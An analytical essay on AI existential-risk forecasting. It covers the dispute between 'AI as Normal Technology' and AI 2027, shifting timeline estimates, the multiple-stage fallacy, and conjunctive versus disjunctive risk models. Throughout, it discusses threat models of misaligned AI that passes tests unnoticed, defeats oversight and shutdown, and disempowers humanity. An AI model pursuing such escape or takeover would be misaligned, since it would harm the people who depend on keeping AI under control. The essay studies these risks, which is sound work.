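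| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether a company could build it in the lab, or would need long feedback from the real world | Timelines |
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much benchmark scores reveal about useful work | Timelines |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not exist before then | Whether developers fix such failures within about ten years or take much longer | Timelines |
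| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important follows quickly | Incentives |
| Alignment is unsolved | Whether other kinds of control can make up for that | Alignment difficulty |
| Today's AI should not run critical systems on its own | Whether people should hand over such control later, with good evidence of safety | High-impact failures |
| Developers should be open about safety and accept outside audits | Nothing stated | High-impact failures |
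| Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Nothing stated | Disempowerment |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | How fast it will happen | Incentives |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automated research would produce an explosion of abilities | Disempowerment |

The two sides agree about alignment more than the table shows. Both expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. This is close to Carlsmith's premise, though his concerns APS systems. So Narayanan and Kapoor, like the superforecasters, are optimistic mostly because they doubt the High-impact failures and Disempowerment premises.

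Kokotajlo's side accepts that people can control weaker AI without aligning it, but expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Much of the dispute about control is therefore about how capable the systems will be. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if people develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

They also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They could still accept Timelines, because a system can be APS without being strong AGI.

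In the Asterisk essay, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, so if mathematics counts as science, both sides were too cautious by more than two years.

### How the AI 2027 forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025 and have since brought them forward. The table gives the median dates for the first three forecasts and, for the last, the year they now consider likely.

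| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that the company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI.

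Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's rise to superintelligence runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Coding agents then improved faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

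One of their simpler methods shows how sensitive such dates are. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from coding uplift, the number of times faster programmers work with AI. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would give and d is the doubling time in months, then

months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

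Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for an automated coder and 5 months for the doubling time. That gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028, six months later than his overall forecast. But estimates of today's uplift vary a lot. An earlier METR study found at most 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The wait would be 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4.

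The biggest reason for the latest change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

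Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

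A surprise that big is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose someone gives the speed-up a 4% chance beforehand, and thinks METR would report it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After the report, that person should raise that chance to 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.096), or about 27%. Kokotajlo's side can reasonably go higher, since it had other evidence and never fully trusted its model. Still, Lifland now expects the superhuman researcher at least two years before the date he gave in August for the automated coder, an easier milestone.

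### Whether automated research leads to superintelligence

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They also didn't consider it a crux, because they expected outside bottlenecks to prevent superintelligence anyway.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now study it directly, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years, so they want to find out whether trials can safely go faster. Some bottlenecks also limit what a dangerous system could do, so their approach depends on choosing the right ones to remove.

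They doubt automated research mainly because AI has improved much more at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method comparable to a recent human one that the models hadn't seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents can complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

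These results make it hard to believe that AI could replace a company's researchers today. They are weaker evidence about late 2027, because the dispute is about how fast the scores will rise.

In a September 2026 post, Narayanan separated several often conflated things: delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Anthropic illustrates the gap between the early stages. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR estimates that the pace of model progress has only doubled. That would still be a very large effect.

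Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the speed-up compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines already doubted that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly excel at everything else, since it would need data from other fields, and METR's report gives them no reason to drop that doubt. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the speed-up.

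This objection seems right about superintelligence, but a system that surpassed people at AI research, hacking and persuasion might be dangerous even if it were poor at running a hospital. Narayanan partly accepts this concern. He thinks people can stay in control as long as they oversee enough points in the research process, but could lose control if recursive self-improvement became fully automated. He would rather regulate that kind of self-improvement than limit computing power. This moves him somewhat closer to Kokotajlo on Disempowerment, because people could lose track of how AI systems build their successors even if those systems aren't superintelligent.

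### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they would be more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it hasn't achieved this and that it isn't inevitable, but METR's findings make it look closer than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended their framework, but made an exception for a sudden break caused by something like recursive self-improvement.

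"AI as Normal Technology" also makes two testable predictions. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, which doesn't refute the prediction but comes close. The other is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction is more relevant to Disempowerment but harder to test safely.

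According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. It is hard to judge whether this has happened without agreeing on how reliable the assistant has to be. In the joint essay, both sides said they wouldn't be surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029.

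Kokotajlo's side has made its view testable mainly by publishing dated forecasts. The slow progress it found in early 2026 was evidence against the scenario, and METR's report was evidence for it. But these test only how fast AI improves, and Kokotajlo has been less accurate about society. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay about the next five years eerily accurate, but Kokotajlo has conceded that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way. His record therefore deserves more weight on Timelines than on how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous system.

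In 2025, the two sides couldn't find a strong disagreement about the near future, but they have one now. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's latest forecast will have failed. If one arrives but superintelligence doesn't follow within a few years, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside bottlenecks slow progress. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but Lifland and colleagues are calling for a slowdown. If their policy succeeds, the forecast will go untested.

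## Nate Silver's six stages and the multiple-stage fallacy

A forecast about an American election has shaped much of the argument over estimates like Carlsmith's 5%. In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to survive: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump no more than a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances together gives about 1.6%.

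Trump won the nomination, and Silver had been slow to change his mind. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January.

### What one surprise can show

Events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty, so Trump's win doesn't prove that Silver's forecast was bad, but it is some evidence that it was. Anyone who said 12% gave the actual result six times the probability that Silver did, so the result favours that forecast over Silver's by six to one.

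According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver admitted that his early numbers on Trump were overconfident rather than unlucky, and that they were educated guesses made without a statistical model. He also warned against overcorrecting. Before the 2012 election he had criticised experts for writing off another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. Silver thought this experience had made him too quick to dismiss Trump.

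Looking back, Silver thought 10–12% would have been a more reasonable starting point. He had counted six to eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom lost. A standard rule estimates a probability from s successes in n attempts as (s + 1) / (n + 2), which gives 1/8 for six failures and 1/10 for eight. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, was suspicious of a revision high enough to be less embarrassing and low enough to stay credible. He doubted Silver would have made it if Trump had lost. One of Wang's readers added that about sixteen people were running, so Silver could just as well have started from 1 in 16.

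The six stages allow a better test of Silver's forecast than the final result does. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's original numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, were at 74%.

Trump's early success made his later success easier. The Princeton Election Consortium's *The GOP's deadline problem* describes a simulation in which, with four candidates left, an average of 30% of the vote won half the delegates through Super Tuesday, when many states vote at once. Trump got 24% in Iowa and 35% in New Hampshire, while several rivals did just well enough to stay in and keep splitting the rest of the vote. The early votes also showed that people who told pollsters they liked Trump would turn out for him, which someone in August could reasonably have doubted.

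If we replace Silver's 25% for the last two stages with 74% and keep his 50% for each of the first four, Trump's chance is 0.5⁴ × 0.74 ≈ 4.6%. That is about three times Silver's original figure, but Trump would still have been a long shot. This correction is probably too large, because market prices in March also reflected how comfortably Trump had passed the early stages. In August, Silver would have had to allow for the possibility that Trump would barely pass them.

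### Three ways to get a number that is too low

In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. Somebody lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Yudkowsky thought that people could do this to almost anything, including things that later happen. He described three errors:

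- *Weak conditioning.* People judge a later stage in the world they expect, instead of one in which all the earlier stages have happened.
- *Reluctance to use extreme probabilities.* People prefer numbers towards the middle, so adding stages pushes the total down.
- *Optional stages treated as required.* There may be other ways to reach the outcome, and the product leaves them out.

Someone can understand conditional probabilities and still condition too weakly. Yudkowsky's explanation is that imagining a surprise doesn't change people's minds as much as living through one. Silver could easily have supposed in August that Trump would win the early states, but he would have found it much harder to work out everything else that would lead him to believe about Republican voters.

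Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can make the estimate for a many-stage outcome far too low. If an outcome has 24 required stages and its true probability is 90%, the average stage needs a probability of about 99.6%. Giving each stage 95% sounds confident, but 0.95²⁴ is only 29%. Someone who never goes above 80% for any stage can't give a ten-stage outcome more than 11%. Yudkowsky thought the markets' 74% for Trump amounted to roughly 90% for getting enough delegates and 80% for winning the convention with them. He said those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them, especially to people who have read a lot about overconfidence.

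Yudkowsky didn't think optional stages mattered much in Silver's case, but they matter a little more in Carlsmith's. In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith mentions that somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident even though it wasn't attractive to deploy. People might also get alignment wrong even if it was easy. A catastrophe could happen, then, even if the Incentives or Alignment difficulty premise were false. Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for such routes, which seems fair for the accidental ones, since few APS systems would exist in a world with no strong reason to build them.

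### Two models of the world

Made-up numbers can illustrate weak conditioning. Suppose an outcome needs five steps, and you think two models of how the world works are equally likely. Each step has a 90% chance under one model and a 30% chance under the other.

The average for each step is 60%, and 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%. But the world follows one model or the other throughout, so the true probability is the average of the two products:

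½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ ½ × 0.590 + ½ × 0.002 ≈ 30%

The chain rule gives the same answer if you condition each step on the success of the earlier ones. Each success is evidence for the first model, which made success three times as likely. After one success, that model's probability rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of the next step succeeding becomes 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%.

| Step | Chance that the 90% model is right, before this step | Correct chance of the step | Chance without conditioning |
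|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 60% |
| All five | | 30% | 8% |

The steps are independent within each model and are connected only because you don't know which model is right. For a more extreme case, suppose a jar's sweets are equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing a hundred blue sweets in a row is one in three, because after the first blue one you know the colour of the rest.

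You can make this mistake even without two well-defined models in mind. Someone who gives Carlsmith's first three steps low probabilities is usually disagreeing with people who give them high ones. Assuming that all three steps come true means assuming that those people were right three times in a row. The skeptic should then give more weight to their view of the fourth step, even if their reasons still sound unconvincing. Similarly, a trader who has lost money to the same person three days in a row has good reason to be careful on the fourth, even if they can't explain the losses.

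However, careful conditioning doesn't always raise the later probabilities. If AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, that is evidence that people are bad at controlling them, which makes Disempowerment more likely. But the damage would also warn governments, which makes Disempowerment less likely. Trump's rivals failed to unite behind one candidate even after his early wins warned them, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic that governments will also fail to respond to AI.

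### Do Carlsmith's reviewers show the problem?

If people's views on the six steps come from a few deeper beliefs, those who give one step a high probability should tend to give the others high probabilities too. The six steps form 15 pairs, and the reviewers' probabilities are positively correlated in 13 of them after conversion to log odds, which spreads out the very high and very low values. If the sign of each correlation were an independent coin flip, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time.

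Some of these correlations have plausible explanations. A reviewer who expects sudden jumps in AI ability has reason to worry about both Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment. One who thinks companies generally give in to temptation has reason to give high numbers for Incentives and High-impact failures.

The 0.4% means very little, though, because the 15 correlations all come from the same dozen people and so aren't independent. The count of 13 also depends on how you handle missing answers. It leaves out the anonymous computer scientist but includes Soares, who worked with three steps. To include him, each of his two 95% estimates is split evenly over the steps it covers. That makes him very high on five steps, which pushes up every correlation between them. Among the nine reviewers who answered all six questions, only 10 of the 15 correlations are positive, or 12 if you also leave out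 Thorstad. *Alignment report reviewer questions* also asked for rough probabilities on claims it described as imprecise, so two reviewers may have been answering somewhat different questions.

Even a perfect correlation between people's estimates for different steps wouldn't prove that any of them had conditioned badly. Lifland gave 75% for Alignment difficulty and 80% for Disempowerment, and Garfinkel gave 15% and 30%. Each could have reached those numbers by assuming the earlier steps had happened and updating correctly. The estimates would still be correlated because they started with different views of the world.

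It is more of a problem for a reader who, like the person with two models, doesn't know which of the nine reviewers to believe. Averaging the reviewers' answers at each step and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the nine results gives 11%. The second method is right for someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right. The first cuts the risk about in half without any new argument for optimism, even though the average at each step may look reasonable. Nearly three quarters of the 11% comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo, so a reader who trusts those two less should end up with a lower estimate.

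### In defence of multiplying

The worst case of the fallacy that Yudkowsky cited was a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen when they die could be brought back by later technology. The blogger, Jeff Kaufman, had listed about thirty things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called the result ridiculous and suggested that a skeptic with a motive would be tempted to add more stages.

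Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered the charges one by one. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, he thought revival was unlikely to be too expensive, because a society able to revive people would probably have very cheap computers. He had looked for other routes to revival and found none that mattered. He gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. He had also wanted cryonics to work. Before doing the calculation, he chose a probability above which he would have signed up.

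He did accept part of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine A, B and C happening and then judge how likely D is as if you had seen them happen, and he took this as a reason to trust such estimates less.

The person who reposted Yudkowsky's essay gave an example of how hard it is to condition properly. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a person would get frozen and stay frozen without a problem. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also attract more research into revival and so reduce most of the later dangers. Kaufman would have had to notice this explanation and any others like it, then adjust each of the remaining numbers.

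Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. Companies often predict sales from their websites by estimating what share of visitors will get through each step on the way to paying, then multiplying those shares. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly, which is a good reply to anyone who rejects the method altogether. But a company can measure how many people who reached the third step went on to the fourth, so its figures are automatically conditional on the earlier steps. No similar measurement is possible for how often AI systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage go on to disempower humanity.

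Other defenders make the simpler point that the chain rule holds for any number of stages. If every stage is required and every conditional probability is right, the product is right too. So a critic can't just count the stages, but has to find one that isn't required or has the wrong probability.

Yudkowsky has tried to do that with Carlsmith's estimate. In the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, he objected that the estimate gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Others pointed out that the premise is only about *strong* incentives to build *APS systems*, and he accepted the correction. The 80% may still be too low, since companies are spending a lot on AI agents, but raising it to 100% would only increase Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%.

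Yudkowsky advises people never to reason in stages like this. That seems to go too far, because a direct estimate doesn't show which step a person got wrong. There is also little evidence about how often the method fails. Yudkowsky gave two examples, and one of them was cryonics, which nobody yet knows will work or not. The superforecasters' answers don't settle the question either, because multiplying their stage estimates gave a higher total than the one they stated in one round and a lower total in the other.

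### Five ways out, and a 2.6% risk

People had the same argument again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: such an AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. A review in Lawfare calls the claim unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

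A philosophy blogger who calls himself Bentham's Bulldog thought the authors were much too sure. He listed five things that could prevent the disaster and estimated the probability that each would work, assuming the earlier ones had failed. The last column starts with 1,000 possible futures and subtracts those in which each one prevents the disaster.

| What might save us | Probability | Futures still in danger |
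|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 900 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 270 |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 81 |
| AI does something alarming, and people shut it down | 60% | 32 |
| AI isn't able to overpower humanity | 20% | 26 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 2.6% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). He didn't find this reassuring, because he thought it made a misaligned superintelligence more likely to kill you than a car accident. He gave roughly another 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as deliberate misuse.

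He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he hadn't committed it, because at each stage he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who gets through the first few stages will very likely get through the rest, whereas better alignment methods could still work after ordinary training had failed. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

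Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on the EA Forum that the argument still contained all three errors Yudkowsky had described. His best evidence is about the second and third rows of the table. Bentham's Bulldog argued that better methods would probably work because developers can shape an AI's drives with reinforcement learning and train it in many different environments. But by that stage ordinary training of this kind has already failed, so those reasons shouldn't count again. Harms would rather merge the two rows into a single 91% chance that some alignment method works, and then ask whether that number is believable.

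The overlap could matter a lot. If the failure of ordinary training means that alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog thought, better methods might have a 40% chance of working instead of 70%, which would double the total to 5.2%. Harms shows that an estimate can be labeled "given that the earlier stages failed" without taking that failure into account, though he doesn't show that 40% is right.

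Harms objects to a remark about extreme probabilities, which says that many of the steps are quite uncertain on "the outside view" (judging by base rates). He thinks it makes no sense to fall back on general uncertainty in the middle of a very specific imagined world. By that reasoning, someone could split the next century into a hundred years, decide that 99% is a suitably modest estimate of the chance of surviving AI in each year, and conclude that AI will probably kill everyone.

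He also mentions routes that the estimate leaves out: misuse, a single rogue system in a world of mostly aligned ones, and people gradually losing out to AI without open conflict. This criticism is weaker because Bentham's Bulldog was estimating the risk from misaligned AI and had given misuse a separate, larger estimate.

Harms also thinks that the list mixes up whether people will build superintelligence with what happens if they do. The book's claim is about the second question, and its authors hope that nobody will build it. If people never do, perhaps because they get scared and ban it in time, that is no evidence against the claim. He suggests using just two stages: we might not build it, and if we do, it might be fine.

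This regrouping makes a big difference even with Bentham's Bulldog's own numbers. If the first and fourth rows move into the question of whether people build it, the chance of catastrophe if they do is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. That is still very far from the near-certainty in the book's title. But Harms says that anybody who puts this risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed, and 7.2% is above that threshold.

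Harms had called the original estimate more confident than the average expert's, but a commenter replied that it was not very different from the 5% median in the largest survey of AI researchers. Another reader, commenting on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of the reply, objected to its long section criticising RLHF, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The reader argued that Bentham's Bulldog had used the term loosely for current alignment methods in general, so showing that RLHF alone is too weak didn't refute him. Harms agreed that he had aimed too narrowly. A third reader thought Harms had been reasonable to take the term literally, because the review didn't use it consistently.

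They also argued about the 60% for a shutdown. Harms said that the AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, act together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. A commenter answered that Harms had the logic backwards. Doom requires every safeguard to fail, so the long list of conditions belongs on the side of doom. The commenter is right about the five safeguards together, but Harms was talking about only one of them, and a single safeguard can depend on many conditions.

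## Listing what survival requires instead

Harms and his commenter disagreed about whether survival or catastrophe requires the long list of conditions. Soares had already argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that survival does, because he thinks most possible futures end in ruin. He was responding to people who kept asking how he could be so sure of an outcome as specific as catastrophe. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse.

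He lists about fifteen things that need to go right, under three headings:

- *The world.* There has to be some way of using early AGI that prevents disaster. A leading organisation has to know about it, accept it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments mustn't get in the way.
- *Technical alignment.* Researchers have to see every lethal problem coming early enough to solve it, and probably do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.
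- *The organisation.* Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the EA Forum, explains the word "disjunctive" in Soares's title. In a conjunctive model, such as Carlsmith's, disaster happens only if every condition on a list holds, whereas in a disjunctive model any one condition is enough. Soares's model is disjunctive because failing at any one of his requirements could be fatal.

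In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland makes a related complaint. Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe happens, and Lifland thinks people should also ask how the world could become safe for good. He compares this to a board game, where players look for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, such a position might be one where the main developers have agreed to slow down and weaker, trustworthy AI systems stop anyone else from building dangerous ones.

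Lifland worries that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to picture one group of systems taking over and to forget how many developers there could be. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of never releasing a dangerous system, the chance that none of them ever releases one is only about 60%. Carlsmith replied that asking about good futures in general would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI, but agreed that it matters whether people reach a state where nobody deploys dangerous systems. Lifland's own answers to the six questions still came to 30%, so someone aware of the problem can use the framing without arriving at a low estimate.

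### One event, two answers

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and someone gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival requires five steps instead, the same probabilities imply about a 3% chance of survival and a 97% chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of each step | Catastrophe, if it needs all five | Catastrophe, if survival needs all five |
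|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 59% | 41% |
| 95% | 77% | 23% |

People who avoid giving probabilities far from 50% will therefore find that whichever outcome they split into requirements looks unlikely. Someone who answers 50% to every question on both lists has given catastrophe a 3% chance on one list and a 97% chance on the other, so some of those answers must be wrong.

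Soares expected people to say that he had warned about the multiple-stage fallacy and then committed it in reverse. He agrees that his conditions are correlated, so survival is more likely than the product of their probabilities. He thinks they are correlated mostly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people are competent enough to have a 99% chance of meeting each of the fifteen conditions, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance. Each condition then has about a 55% chance overall, and multiplying the fifteen chances together puts survival at about 0.01%. The correct figure is 8.6%, nearly all of it from the case in which people are competent.

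In a model like this, the long list adds very little to the 91% chance of ruin. Nearly all of that chance comes from the judgement that people are probably not competent enough. Soares's evidence for that judgement includes the response to Covid by the US government, which he says banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

A commenter called titotal noticed that the list also leaves out the assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. This assumption is close to Disempowerment, the step that accounts for most of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, argued that evolution never selected people for doing science, a point Scott Alexander later made about forecasting. Bensinger also pointed out that only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional at Go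 and the last time a professional beat the best program. Go may be a poor guide, because a program can practise it by playing itself, and an AI can't practise overthrowing governments that way.

### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), list ways to survive instead of requirements. They think humanity has four main ones:

- *Technical plateau:* the science is too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
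- *Cultural plateau:* people ban the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight:* some AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. Despite the paper's title, catastrophe is still the outcome that requires several conditions to hold, as it is for Carlsmith. The table starts with 10,000 possible futures and, for each story in turn, removes those in which it leads to survival, assuming the earlier stories have failed.

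| Futures still in danger | 10% for each story | 50% for each story | 90% for each story |
|---|---|---|---|
| After technical plateau | 9,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| After cultural plateau | 8,100 | 2,500 | 100 |
| After alignment | 7,290 | 1,250 | 10 |
| After oversight | 6,561 | 625 | 1 |
| Chance of destruction | 66% | 6.25% | 0.01% |

The optimist in the last column gives each story nine times the probability that the pessimist does, and arrives at a chance of destruction 6,561 times lower. The probabilities can also differ between stories. Someone who gives them 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in that order, gets a 21.6% chance of destruction.

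These totals aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because the model covers a few thousand years and his estimate only runs to 2070. The definitions also differ. In the model, destruction includes extinction, near-extinction and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI governs and leaves people free in their private lives.

### The case against each way out

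*Technical plateau.* Cappelen and colleagues take seriously the idea that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising. But AI could help design better AI, and millions of roughly human-level systems could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. Some skeptics say that language models will run out of human text to learn from, or that they will never learn to plan. Such obstacles might delay powerful AI by decades, which would matter a lot for a 2070 deadline but not much over thousands of years.

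A *cultural plateau* would require governments to ban AI and keep the ban in place for millennia. They would have to agree that AI threatens everyone, give up its profits and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, but small accidents are easy to dismiss, and ones big enough to persuade everyone are less likely. People would also have to blame AI itself, not a fault that engineers could fix. Cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. The Hindenburg disaster did end the development of airships, but that was less than a century ago, so it doesn't show that people would give up a technology for millennia.

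*Alignment.* AI wouldn't need to be good, only to lack any reason to destroy people. But a company whose AI flew off into space and left everyone alone would go back to work on one it could use. Useful AI systems will work for companies in conflict with each other and will compete with people for energy and other resources. The critic Rory Svarc objected that countries also have conflicting goals and don't inevitably destroy each other. *Responses to Critics* answers that countries deter each other because their strength is roughly comparable, and that people may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. That is a good answer for superintelligence but a weaker one for the first systems that try to harm people.

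*Oversight.* Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up. A one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal failure each year becomes a 39% chance over 5,000 years. AI could help make AI safer, but dangerous new abilities will sometimes appear before the safeguards do. If oversight works well, developers will probably use it to build more powerful systems. The total risk depends on whether the yearly risk falls over time, and the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy depended on the same question.

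Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, then anyone who wants to keep their estimate of the risk below 5% must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance. They call this quite a strong attitude, but giving each of these two stories a 50% chance already produces a combined chance of 75%.

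The argument is stronger against the skeptics in the eight-week debate, whose median estimate was about 0.1%. If the chance of a plateau is 80%, an estimate of 0.1% requires alignment or oversight to work 99.5% of the time in the remaining cases. But those skeptics were forecasting only to 2100, and they thought most of the danger would come later.

### Stories that fail together, and stories nobody thought of

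Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 50% for every story isn't a neutral starting point. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment has failed, some methods of oversight have failed with it. If half of those methods need aligned AI, someone who would otherwise give oversight a 50% chance of working should give it 25%, which raises the total chance of catastrophe from 6.25% to 9.4%. Leaving oversight at 50% is the weak conditioning that Yudkowsky warned about.

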